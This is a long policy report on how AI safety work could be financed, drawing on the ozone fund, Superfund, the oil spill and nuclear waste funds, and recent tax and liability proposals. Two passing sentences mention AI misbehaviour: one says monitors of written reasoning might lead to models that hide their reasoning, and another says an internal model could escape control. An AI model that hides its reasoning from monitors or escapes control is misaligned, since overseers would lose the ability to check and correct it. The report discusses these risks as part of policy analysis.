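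Finally, a fixed scale settles each donor's share before the talks begin, so governments argue only about the total. Under voluntary pledging, each donor can hold back in the hope that others will give more. But binding duties and a fixed scale did not protect the ozone fund when donors decided to cut back. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which relies on pledges, had a target of $18 billion for its latest replenishment, according to Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*, and ended with $12.64 billion, according to the Global Fund (2026). That is 70% of its target, a larger share than the ozone fund got of the panel's estimate nine months later. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the panel's estimate is a needs assessment, while a fund may set a fundraising target at a level it thinks donors can afford.

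### The UN's Global Fund for AI

The United Nations has proposed an international fund for AI, but its main purpose is to help poorer countries use the technology. The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI suggested the fund to provide models, computing power and training, according to *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024). In September 2024 the UN's members asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, how voluntary contributions could pay for such work. He responded in July 2025 with a report on how every country could reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

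In February 2026 Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News (2026)). The comparison makes the sum look affordable but doesn't explain why countries need $3 billion rather than $1 billion or $30 billion. The money would go towards skills, data and cheap access to computing power. Guterres also welcomed a network that governments had formed to cooperate on AI skills in developing countries (South Asian Herald (2026)). Such a network can share courses and advice, but it would need contributions to buy computing power.

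$3 billion is slightly more than philanthropists and Anthropic together are spending on AI safety in 2026. Even a fund for access could improve safety somewhat, because its money for skills could train people to run the incident reporting systems that many countries lack. But wider access would also let more people misuse AI and leave more hospitals and utilities dependent on systems that might fail. Reserving part of the fund for incident reporting and cyber defence would be a sensible compromise.

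### Could anyone cost AI safety this way?

A panel could estimate costs for some AI safety work almost as easily as for refrigerants. Suppose the leading developers release 20 major models a year, and a government wants 15 experts to test each one for two months. That is 50 person-years of work, or $25 million if an expert costs $500,000 a year. If each of the 144 countries that the ozone fund supports hired ten people to handle AI incidents, at $100,000 each, that would cost $144 million a year. These inputs are invented, but experts could replace them with real ones, and a 50% error in either estimate would still leave a workable budget.

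The cost of alignment research is much harder to estimate. The ozone fund pays for substitutes that factories can already buy, so its panel can estimate the cost by multiplying quantity by price. Nobody knows how many experiments alignment will take, or whether the methods now under study will be enough. The ozone panel's highest estimate for 2027–29 is less than 40% above its lowest. For AI, Jones's corrected model gives spending levels from zero to 8% of GDP a year, depending on the assumed risk.

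An AI panel might still be able to estimate the cost of the next stage. The ozone panel has little experience of HFC plans, but it gives a figure for three years and rough figures for the following six, and promises to correct them later. An AI panel could likewise build on the survey by O'Brien and colleagues to ask which experiments would teach researchers the most over the next two years, and what those would cost. A government could use such an estimate to decide how much it could usefully spend now, but not to work out the cost of solving the whole problem. A minister who mistook it for the full cost would stop funding the work too early.

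The choice of panel members would also matter, because AI researchers would receive much of the money and so have an interest in a high estimate. The ozone treaty has a milder form of this problem, which governments partly addressed by telling the panel to use the costs of past projects as well as official limits. AI has few completed projects to draw on, but an AI fund could require grantees to report the cost and results of each experiment, so that later estimates could be based on those reports.

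The list of needs can change as well. HFCs came into wide use partly because they spared the ozone layer, and governments later had to pay to reduce them because they warm the climate. An AI safety method could also create a new problem. For instance, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning might lead developers to train models that hide their reasoning. A needs assessment for AI would therefore need frequent revision. The ozone fund took about a year to get from its terms of reference to an agreed sum, which has to last three years, while Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety grew about sixfold in two years. One solution is to guarantee a minimum for three years, so that research groups can hire, and decide on additions every year.

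Paying only the incremental cost would be a useful rule for AI, because it would avoid spending public money on safety work that developers already do for commercial reasons. But the rule is harder to apply to a laboratory than to a factory, because an engineer can price new factory equipment, while only the company knows what its laboratory had planned. A fund could avoid most of that difficulty by leaving large developers to pay their own costs and supporting those who have little money and could lose a lot, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software and governments that cannot afford their own testers.

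The ozone fund's assessments also depend on a political decision, because governments had to agree on the cuts before a panel could calculate their cost. No treaty gives countries a list of AI safety duties with deadlines. Until one does, an international panel would have to choose the duties as well as estimate their cost, and donors could reject its total by disputing the list. A smaller group of countries could start with duties they already accept, such as testing new models and reporting incidents, and share the cost under the ozone fund's rule. For a fund of $1 billion a year, the largest contributor would pay at most $220 million. If the United States were the largest contributor, that maximum would be 22 times what Congress now gives CAISI.

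## Levies on hazardous industries: Superfund, oil spills and nuclear waste

A levy on an industry raises money without donors having to agree every few years on how much to give. Three American funds have relied on levies for decades. Superfund cleans up land contaminated with toxic waste, and the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for the first response to spills. Congress created the Nuclear Waste Fund to pay for burying waste from nuclear power stations. That fund holds more than $50 billion, but the country still has no site for burying the waste.

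### Superfund

The 1980 law behind Superfund makes companies pay to clean up hazardous substances they released. The fund covers sites where the companies responsible cannot pay or no longer exist. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) describes the history of the taxes that originally provided most of its money. Congress taxed oil because petrochemicals were a common source of contamination. It also taxed 42 basic chemicals that manufacturers use to make many others, so a short list covered much of the industry. In 1986 it added a tax on imported products made from those chemicals and a small tax on the income of large companies in every industry.

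| Tax | Rate in 1995 | Rate since the taxes returned |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil and imported petroleum | 9.7 cents a barrel | 16.4 cents in 2023, rising with inflation to 18 cents in 2026 |
| 42 basic chemicals | $0.22 to $4.87 a ton | $0.44 to $9.74 a ton |
| Income of large companies | 0.12% of income above $2 million a year | None |

The taxes expired at the end of 1995. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, had spent the last of the tax money by the end of fiscal 2003, and general taxpayers then covered most of the cost. *Superfund* (2015), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that yearly appropriations fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, in 2013 prices. The number of sites where EPA finished construction each year fell by 84%, and the list of the most contaminated sites outside federal land grew from 1,054 to 1,158.

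The loss of the taxes probably explains only part of this decline. Completions fell about twice as much as EPA's spending on long-term clean-ups, which fell by about 43%, perhaps because EPA had finished the easier sites first. Congress could have kept the budget up from general revenue, and even while the taxes were in force, EPA could not spend them without a yearly vote. But EPA was short of money. GAO's *Superfund* (2010) reported that the agency's estimated costs exceeded its funding, and that people faced unacceptable exposure at 75 sites.

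Congress brought back the chemicals tax in July 2022 and the oil tax in January 2023. It doubled the 1995 rates on chemicals, which roughly made up for inflation. The chemicals tax runs until the end of 2031, while the oil tax has no end date. A December 2022 law lets EPA spend each year's receipts in the following year without a vote in Congress.

The receipts were hard to predict. The government first expected about $2.5 billion for 2024, then lowered that to about $1.2 billion, and nearly all of the difference was in the chemicals tax. Receipts have since improved, and the Treasury collected $1.61 billion in the year to September 2025, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026).

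Much of the tax revenue replaced money that Congress had been appropriating. Before the taxes returned, Congress appropriated roughly $1.2 billion a year. In 2026 it appropriated $283 million, which together with the taxes gives EPA about $1.9 billion. Each dollar of tax therefore added about 43 cents to the programme, before inflation, and saved general taxpayers the other 57 cents. This is reasonable if the aim is to make the industry pay, but disappointing if it is to clean up more sites. A levy for AI safety would displace little existing funding at first, because CAISI gets only $10 million a year.

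EPA started new clean-up projects at 22 sites in 2023 and planned to start at 25 more in 2024, according to EPA (2025). It may not be able to spend much faster. E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall* reports that the government expected the fund's uncommitted balance to grow from $5.5 billion in 2024 to $6 billion in 2025, and quotes a former head of EPA's waste office who thought the agency should worry about being criticized for not spending it. Some of that balance is probably money from settlements with polluters, which EPA keeps in separate accounts and can use only at the sites each settlement names. These accounts held $3.7 billion in late 2025, but more than half of the 1,343 sites on the priority list had no settlement money available.

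### The oil spill fund

Congress created the oil spill fund in 1986, but the tax that pays for it took effect only in January 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez had spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The tax began at 5 cents a barrel and reached 9 cents in 2017. The law has no formula linking the rate to the expected cost of spills. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the right size for the fund depends on whether Congress wants it to cover a catastrophic spill or only smaller ones.

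The Coast Guard administers the fund. Without a congressional vote, it can use up to $150 million a year to respond to spills and compensate people who suffer losses, but other spending needs an appropriation. The fund can pay at most $1.5 billion for any one incident, so that a single spill cannot empty it. The government recovers the cost from the company responsible, though the law often limits how much the company owes.

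The tax has lapsed several times, once for more than ten years. It expired again on 31 December 2025, according to KPMG's *“Oil spill tax” imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026). The Superfund oil tax applies to the same barrels at about twice the rate and raised $905 million in the year to September 2024, so the lapse probably costs the spill fund between $450 million and $500 million a year. The fund can operate without the tax for now. Its balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, enough to pay the maximum amount for six incidents, and it earned $362 million in interest in 2024, more than its recent annual spending.

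The fund has never had to cover a catastrophic spill that the responsible companies could not pay for. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 released more than 100 million gallons of oil and cost BP and other companies about $67 billion, which they paid directly. If they had gone bankrupt, the fund could have covered less than 2% of that cost under the limit then in force. The fund works well for ordinary spills, where cleanup has to start before liability is settled.

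Some of those who create the hazard do not pay the oil spill tax. Crude oil from oil sands is exempt, although the fund covers spills of it. Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire* reports that the fund also covers cargo ships, which do not pay the tax, and that refiners and importers usually pass the tax on to their customers.

### The Nuclear Waste Fund

Under a law signed in January 1983, power companies paid one-tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. In return, the Department of Energy was to begin taking their waste by the end of January 1998. The fees had to cover the cost of disposal, according to the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Waste Fund*. The department had to check every year whether the fees were enough and propose a new rate to Congress if they were not.

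For each check, the department estimated the cost of the whole programme, from choosing a site to sealing it a century or more later. It then added up expected fees and interest and subtracted the costs. A positive final balance meant the fee was high enough.

| Year | Estimated cost of the programme | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $18 billion to $20 billion, in 1982 dollars | Fee high enough, assuming 3% inflation |
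| 1989 | $24 billion to $33 billion, in 1988 dollars | Fund already short by $2.4 billion to $4.1 billion |
| 2008 | $96 billion, in 2007 dollars | Final balance between −$275 billion and +$794 billion |
| 2013 | A very wide range | Final balance between −$2 trillion and +$4.9 trillion |

The first estimate is from the *Report on financing the disposal of commercial spent nuclear fuel*. For the 1989 shortfall, GAO (1990) cites an independent review inside the department. The department had skipped its own checks for 1988 and 1989, and it owed the fund about $480 million for waste from nuclear weapons. GAO's main concern was that costs rose with inflation but the fee did not. The department could not charge more for electricity already sold, so any shortfall would fall on the power stations still running or on taxpayers. GAO recommended tying the fee to inflation, but the rate stayed the same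 for another 24 years and lost nearly half its value.

The 2008 result comes from the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2007 Civilian Radioactive Waste Management Fee Adequacy Assessment Report* (2008), which tested 28 combinations of economic forecasts and government shares of the cost. The balance was positive in 18 of them, and the department left the fee unchanged. The range was so wide mainly because of compound interest. The last fees would arrive in 2046, and the fund would then have to last until 2133. Over those 87 years, $50 billion left unspent would grow to about $280 billion at 2% interest after inflation, or $1.5 trillion at 4%.

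All of these checks were for a repository at a known place or of a known design. In 2010 the government began to abandon its chosen site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but continued to collect about $750 million a year. The power companies and state regulators went to court, and in 2012 the judges ordered a proper check. The department reported the range from −$2 trillion to +$4.9 trillion and said it could not tell whether the fee was too high or too low. The appeals court called that range "absolutely useless" in *Natl Assoc., Reg. Util Commiss v. Department of Energy* (Silberman, 2013). It thought it unfair to charge companies for a repository that the government could not describe, and ordered the department to propose a fee of zero. Collection stopped in May 2014.

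Interest has kept the Nuclear Waste Fund's balance growing without the fee. By September 2025 it was $51.4 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Power companies had paid in $21.8 billion since 1983, and interest and other gains had added $37.3 billion. The waste programme spent $22 million in fiscal 2025.

Meanwhile, the companies have been suing the government over the cost of storing waste that it should have begun collecting in 1998. They had received $5.3 billion by 2015. General taxpayers, not the fund, pay the damages. The government's estimated liability had reached $44.5 billion by 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion*.

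### How the budget rules kept the money from being spent

The US budget treats the nuclear fee and the spending it is meant to pay for as unrelated. The fee counts as mandatory because a permanent law requires it, while the spending is discretionary, so Congress has to appropriate it each year, usually within an overall limit. The Department of Energy blames this separation on the deficit-control laws that Congress passed from 1985 onwards.

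Suppose that power companies pay $750 million in fees in a year and Congress is considering spending $250 million on disposal. The fees are still collected and reduce the deficit whatever Congress decides. The committee that handles the $250 million can't use the fees to offset it, so disposal has to fit under the same spending limit as everything else the committee funds. If the committee gives disposal nothing, it has $250 million more for other programmes. By 2007 Congress had appropriated less than 45% of the fees.

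Saving fees in the Nuclear Waste Fund does not make later spending easier, because the Treasury uses the cash for other government spending and gives the fund bonds in exchange. Bearden (2015), in *Nuclear Waste Fund*, explains that the fees reduced the deficit in the year they arrived, so using them again to offset later spending would count them twice. To spend $1 billion from the fund today, Congress would have to raise taxes, borrow or cut something else, just as it would if the fund were empty. Cawley (2015), in *The Federal Government's Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act*, calculates that fees exceeded spending by $14 billion between 1983 and 2015, which lowered deficits by the same amount.

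Congress had some warning of the nuclear waste fund's budget problems in 1982, before the fee existed, when its Office of Technology Assessment noted that the president's budget already counted on a fee to save the government $235 million in one year. Thirty years later, the federal Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future found that the programme faced "exactly the budget constraints and uncertainties that the fund was created to avoid" (quoted in Nuclear Energy Institute, 2012). The commission wanted new fee income to be made available to the programme first, without waiting for legislation, and Congress then to set up an independent organisation to manage the waste. A court ruling stopped the fees about two years later, so there was no new income to make available.

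The budget rules were only one obstacle. The department blamed budget cuts for delays at Yucca Mountain, but the government gave up on the site largely for political reasons, and more money would not have changed that. If the department had been free to spend every fee as it arrived, it might have spent billions more on a site that never opened.

Congress has written different rules for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. It first sets the commission's budget, and the commission then charges the industry fees based on that budget, which offset the spending in the same year. This would suit an AI testing centre with steady costs. If Congress gave CAISI $100 million and charged developers $100 million, the deficit would stay the same and no other programme would have to shrink. The method is less suitable for an emergency reserve, because the fees cover each year's spending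 and don't build up a balance.

### Past harm or future harm

Superfund mostly pays for contamination that has already happened, which makes it hard to tax the right companies. A careful chemical company founded last year pays the same rate as one that dumped waste for decades. A company that has to clean up a site may pay twice, through the clean-up and the tax. Supporters reply that the tax collects money from companies while they can still pay, since some will be bankrupt by the time anyone finds their waste.

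The nuclear fee is fairer in this respect, because customers pay for disposal when they use the electricity that creates the waste. It was also easier to justify than an AI safety levy would be, because every kilowatt-hour of nuclear power leaves waste that somebody must deal with. Most AI models will never cause a disaster, and nobody can say how much research would prevent one.

None of the three funds spends much on preventing harm. PEER, an environmental campaign group, proposed using the oil spill fund for measures such as stricter tanker inspections, and says the government has resisted. An AI fund would have to spend most of its money before a disaster, because a developer that caused a very large one could not pay for the damage. It could still use the oil spill fund's method for smaller incidents. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the fund could pay for repairs the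 same day and recover the cost from the developer later.

### Discouraging the hazard or raising revenue

A levy discourages a hazard only if safer behaviour lowers the bill. Suppose two companies ship the same amount of oil. One has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion spill, and the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected harm is $1 million a year from the first and $100,000 from the second, but a tax per barrel charges them equally. The oil spill tax was also less than 0.2% of the price of crude by PEER's estimate, so it hardly affected how much oil people used. The Superfund taxes likewise ignore how carefully a company handles its chemicals. Companies in these industries take care mainly because they may have to pay for the damage they cause.

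An AI levy based on computing power would have the same weakness, because a developer with excellent safeguards would pay as much as one with none. A lower rate for models that pass independent safety tests would give developers a reason to make their models safer. But the tests would have to be hard to cheat, and the fund's income would fall as more models passed. If the main purpose is to pay for research, a tax on something easy to measure is probably better, with regulation or liability to discourage dangerous behaviour.

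### Protecting the income and the spending

A legislature can stop a fund's income, its spending or both, and protecting one does not protect the other.

| Fund | Is the levy permanent? | How much can the agency spend without a yearly vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Superfund | Oil tax yes; chemicals tax until 2031 | All of the previous year's tax receipts |
| Oil spill fund | No; expired at the end of 2025 | Up to $150 million a year |
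| Nuclear Waste Fund | Yes in law, but zero since 2014 | Nothing |

Superfund now has the strongest protection of the three, though Congress added it only after more than 26 years without the taxes. The oil spill fund's arrangement is a sensible compromise for emergencies, because officials can act at once while legislators still control the larger sums. An AI research fund could have automatic access to enough money to honour its existing grants but need a vote for new programmes.

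The nuclear waste ruling let companies stop paying the fee because the law tied it to the cost of disposal, which the government could no longer estimate. An AI levy that had to match the cost of making AI safe would be easy to challenge in the same way, since estimates of what to spend on AI safety range from nothing to several per cent of GDP. Congress could avoid this by fixing the rate in law as an ordinary tax, or by linking it to a short list of tasks with known costs, such as testing each new model.

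## Proposals to tax AI companies for safety or recovery

Several American proposals would make AI companies pay for harm that their technology might cause. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier wants states to charge them for recovery after harm occurs. Ben Gil Friedman, a law student, wants the leading developers to cover each other's unpaid damages after a catastrophe. Bills from Senators Mark Kelly and Bernie Sanders would collect money or shares without waiting for a disaster, but mainly to help workers and raise living standards. Neither bill appears to reserve anything for catastrophic risk.

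### Frazier's AI Superfund

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes charging both AI developers and large companies that adopt AI. Developers would help fund public spending on recovery from cyberattacks that their models made possible. Companies that used AI to replace many workers quickly would help fund income support and retraining.

He compares developers with carmakers, which are liable for defects but not for accidents that drivers alone cause. In his view, developers should not release a model if they cannot stop people from using it to do serious harm. He thinks dividing the bill may be easier than it looks, because a few companies dominate the market. When he wrote, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models, some of which had more than 100 million users a month.

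The name comes from the 1980 Superfund for toxic waste, but Frazier modeled the proposal on a 2024 Vermont law that charges fossil fuel companies for the costs of climate change.

### Vermont's formula

The Vermont General Assembly's 2024 *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program* covers companies whose coal, oil and gas caused more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2024. It holds them strictly liable, so the state does not have to prove they did anything wrong. The money they pay is for adapting to climate change, for example through flood defences, stronger roads and preparations for extreme weather.

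The state treasurer estimates what the emissions have cost Vermont and will cost it in future. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Liability of responsible parties*, each company then pays that cost in proportion to its share of the emissions. If the cost is $1 billion and a company caused 2% of the emissions, it owes $20 million. It can pay the full amount within six months, or pay $4 million by then and $2 million in each of the next eight years.

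Two of Vermont's detailed rules for charging fossil fuel companies would be useful for AI. If a company owns at least 10% of another fossil fuel business, Vermont adds a proportional share of that business's emissions to the company's own. An AI law with the same rule would cover technology companies that own large stakes in developers. Vermont can also reduce a refiner's bill if it has already charged another company for extracting the same oil. AI has a similar overlap, because one company may train a model that another builds into a product.

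Frazier wrote that Vermont hoped to know the total cost and each company's share by mid-January 2025, but the treasurer's report is now due in January 2027, according to the Vermont General Assembly's *State Treasurer report on the cost to Vermont*. The estimate relies on attribution science, which models how much greenhouse gases raised the likelihood of a particular flood or heatwave, as Insurance Journal's *Climate Cost Report Underway Even as Vermont’s Climate Law Faces Lawsuits* (2025) explains. An AI Superfund would need a comparable way of estimating how many cyberattacks would not have happened without AI.

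### The law in court

Vermont's law was still in effect in October 2026 but faced a pending legal challenge, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued*. At a hearing in March, a lawyer for the US Justice Department argued that nobody can trace a flood in Vermont to oil from Texas or Saudi Arabia. Vermont replied that it was using a state's ordinary powers to raise revenue and protect its residents, according to WTOP News' *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026).

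Federal judges have struck down a similar law in New York, which would have collected $75 billion over 25 years. They ruled on 31 August and 23 September 2026 that the federal Clean Air Act overrides it and that it intrudes on foreign affairs, according to The Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026). The court rejected the state's argument that it was charging for past emissions rather than limiting future ones. New York appealed in October. The law firm Dechert thinks the rulings signal how a court may decide Vermont's case (*New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted*, 2026).

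An AI Superfund would have somewhat better prospects, because no federal law regulates AI as thoroughly as the Clean Air Act regulates emissions. If Congress passed the draft Great American AI Act, however, courts might have to decide whether its override of state AI laws covered charges for damages. A state that charged a Chinese developer could also face the foreign affairs objection. Congress could avoid the conflict between state and federal law by creating the fund itself.

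### Charging for harm that has not happened

Vermont's formula works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but the harm from AI use varies with whose model is used. Suppose AI-assisted cyberattacks cost a state $100 million. Dividing that cost by market share would charge a developer with 40% of the market $40 million, even if its safeguards had stopped nearly every attacker and most attackers had used a small rival's model. Frazier calls dividing the cost fairly and accurately "a big if", and admits that his plan depends on it.

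The formula fits a single catastrophe even less well. Vermont can measure 30 years of emissions, but before an AI catastrophe a state could measure only the risk. It could charge for that risk, but nobody can establish the probability well enough to defend the bill in court. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm, for example, the charge would be $100 million a year. If the state waits until after the catastrophe to charge, the money comes too late for prevention and the company may be bankrupt.

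An AI Superfund is therefore better suited to repeated, moderate harm, such as a steady rise in cyberattacks. The recovery money could also pay for better defences against the next attack, as Vermont plans to spend its money preparing for future floods.

### Shared residual liability

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, each in proportion to how risky it was. The proposal is based on the insurance guaranty associations in American states, through which other insurers cover customers' claims when an insurer fails.

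If a developer causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $200 billion, shared liability would require the other developers to pay the remaining $300 billion. A competitor with a 30% share of that would owe $90 billion. If the chance of such a disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, the competitor's expected loss is $90 million a year. A safety tool that halved the chance would save the competitor $45 million a year, compared with nothing if liability were not shared. The competitor might therefore give the tool for free to the developer that needed it.

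Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on audits and safety practices. He would exempt these agreements from antitrust law, in case a court treated them as collusion. Developers could also form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, that charges safer members less. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests an insurance requirement designed to encourage a mutual or specialised insurer for catastrophic risks. The requirement would bar a developer from insuring itself through a company it owns.

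Friedman's method of dividing the bill could weaken the incentive to be careful. He suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, a model's parameter count and AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so, as with a levy on computing power, better safeguards would not lower a developer's bill unless the formula also counted safety tests.

Developers might also take more risks if they expected competitors to pay for the damage. Friedman's simplest solution is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before its competitors pay anything. But he worries that bankruptcy could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, or pass its staff and technology to a less careful owner. A government could instead let competitors pay earlier and treat their payments as loans.

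A harder problem is that an AI catastrophe might ruin several developers at once. Insurers can usually absorb the failure of one competitor because their own businesses are still healthy. After an AI catastrophe, customers and investors might abandon the whole industry, or governments might shut down its models. The $300 billion might then not exist when victims needed it. Developers could instead pay beforehand into a reserve invested outside AI, but that would be a levy as well as a liability rule.

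Liability also gives companies no extra reason to prevent the very worst disasters. As the magazine Noema points out, nobody could sue over human extinction, and even a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible. If developers shared liability, the most they could lose would rise from the value of one company to the value of the whole industry. For an industry of five companies worth $2 trillion each, that limit would be $10 trillion, the value usually placed on a million lives, and a disaster that killed everyone would cost them no more. Shared liability could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, because safeguards against smaller disasters may prevent larger ones too. But unlike a tax, it would raise no money for research or preparedness before a disaster.

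### What to tax

Besides the chip tax that Jones raises, governments could tax computing power, training data, revenue or company shares.

| Tax base | How easy to measure | Main ways to avoid the tax | Effect on development | Stability of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Easy, because there are few large makers | Smuggling, or using chips abroad | Makes computing dearer for everyone | Low, because sales follow investment |
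| Computing power | Fairly easy in large data centres | Training abroad, or splitting up training runs | Slows large training runs most directly | Moderate |
| Training data | Hard, because companies keep their datasets secret | Training in stages, or hiding data | Could spare small, specialised models | Low |
| Revenue | Fairly easy from company accounts | Bundling AI with other products | Little direct effect on training | Fairly high while sales grow |
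| Company shares | Easy if investors trade them | Moving the company abroad | Makes raising capital harder | Low, because prices and dividends vary |

A chip tax would be simple to collect, but much of it would fall on companies and universities that pose little danger. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power is probably outside the leading developers. The tax would also favour companies that had already bought their chips.

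A tax on computing power could apply only to the largest training runs, although developers would then have a reason to split them up. Developers that used the same amount of computing would also pay the same tax, even though the first to train a model with a dangerous new ability adds more risk than one that trains a similar model a year later. A threshold that rose with the most capable models would partly solve this problem. But there are only about five leading developers, so a government that wanted to prevent a particular training run could more easily require a licence.

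A tax on training data could be proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by the number of parameters. The tax on a model with a thousand times as much data and a thousand times as many parameters would then be a million times as large, so the developer of a small medical model would pay almost nothing. The calculation would need to include data from earlier stages of training. It would also need a rule for AI-generated data, which a company can produce in almost any quantity.

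Revenue is probably the best tax base for a modest research fund, but a developer could use its most powerful model only inside the company and pay nothing, even though an internal model can also escape control. A House bill from Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee is meant to close some of the gaps. It would charge the higher of 2% of the value of tokens (the small units of data that models process) or 3% of revenue from AI services and some dealings with affiliated companies, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would go towards creating jobs.

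### The rate for $1 billion or $10 billion

The rate depends on the size of the tax base. The first two rows below use assumed round numbers. The others use Anthropic's spending in the second quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, and the expected yearly cost of its five largest computing contracts.

| Tax base | Size, $ billion a year | Rate for $1 billion | Rate for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
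| Leading developers' revenue | 100 (assumed) | 1% | 10% |
| AI chip sales | 400 (assumed) | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | 22 | 4.5% | 45% |
| Anthropic's five largest computing contracts, once in full use | 103 | 1% | 9.7% |

If the tax base were half as large, the rate would have to be twice as high to raise the same amount. Higher rates also shrink the base. If a 10% tax led customers to buy a fifth less, $100 billion of revenue would fall to $80 billion, and the tax would raise $8 billion instead of $10 billion.

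Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models. On annual revenue of $100 billion, the tax would raise $3 billion, somewhat more than philanthropists and Anthropic together are spending on AI safety in 2026. But Amodei wants the government to redistribute the money to the public, not spend it on safety research.

Taxes at these rates would hardly slow AI development. If the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, a 2.5% tax on chips delays a buyer by less than a month. A tax high enough to cause a long delay would raise much less money than its rate suggests, because companies would buy fewer chips or buy them elsewhere.

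### Kelly's fund for workers

The bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced in September 2026 would create a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). New taxes on digital advertising revenue, the use of AI and AI companies' "excess profits" would pay for this AI Horizon Fund. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. When Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise, Kelly's office gave no estimate, according to *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

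The money would support training and small businesses, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks. Roll Call's account mentions no share for catastrophic risk. One of the bill's purposes is "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence", which is broad enough to include defence against cyberattacks, but the listed programmes are for workers and businesses. If Congress added safety research, $1 billion would be a thirtieth of the initial funding.

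An earlier version of the plan would have kept the fund outside the normal appropriations process, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership*. That could avoid the Nuclear Waste Fund's problem of collecting money that no one is allowed to spend, but it would help AI safety only if the law named safety as a purpose.

### Sanders's wealth fund

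The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would take shares instead of cash. Any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of its stock. The bill's definition of AI includes data centres, chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Companies with other businesses would first have to separate them from their AI business.

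A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates the government's stake at $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value a year, or $350 billion, about $1,000 for each American. Congress would use the money for direct payments and for living standards, including health care, education, housing and a habitable environment. The listed uses do not include safety research or preparedness for AI disasters, though setting aside 1% of the yearly payout for them would provide $3.5 billion.

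The fund could have difficulty finding cash for its payouts, because the bill does not require it to sell shares and a growing company may pay no dividends. A much smaller stake would be enough to fund safety work. At a 5% annual payout, raising $1 billion a year would take shares worth $20 billion, or about 0.14% of the companies' total value of $14 trillion. Raising $10 billion a year would take a stake of about 1.4%.

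Sanders's fund might affect safety more through its votes than through its money. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors, and it would have to promote public safety, among other goals, even at the expense of profit. One member would represent public safety or national security. The summary describes another as an expert in AI safety, but the bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI.

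The commission could oppose a dangerous release, but the bill forbids it from coordinating the conduct of competing companies. That might prevent it from making them all slow down together, which is what stopping a race requires. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would create a new regulatory regime for the industry. Neither Sanders's bill nor Kelly's had a co-sponsor in late September.

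### Objections to a tax

Companies would probably pass some of the tax on to customers. If customers paid all of a 3% tax, a $20 monthly subscription would cost about 60 cents more, a modest price for protection that benefits them too. A greater danger is that a large tax on the leading developers would push people towards cheaper models with weaker safeguards. Taxing every large seller at the same rate would reduce this danger, but free models that people run themselves would still go untaxed.

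Companies might also move abroad to avoid a tax. A tax on sales to American customers would apply wherever the seller was based. A tax on computing power would be easier to avoid, since a developer can build its next data centre in another country. Sanders's bill would continue to tax a company that moved abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same. It would also require buyers of more than $25 million of AI services or equipment to report the purchases to the tax authority. These rules would make avoidance harder, but they could not stop investors from backing new companies abroad.

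ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law for American states, would ban special taxes on AI and urge Congress to do the same. Equal treatment is a reasonable principle for ordinary software, but a charge on AI need not be discriminatory if it is for risks that other software does not pose.

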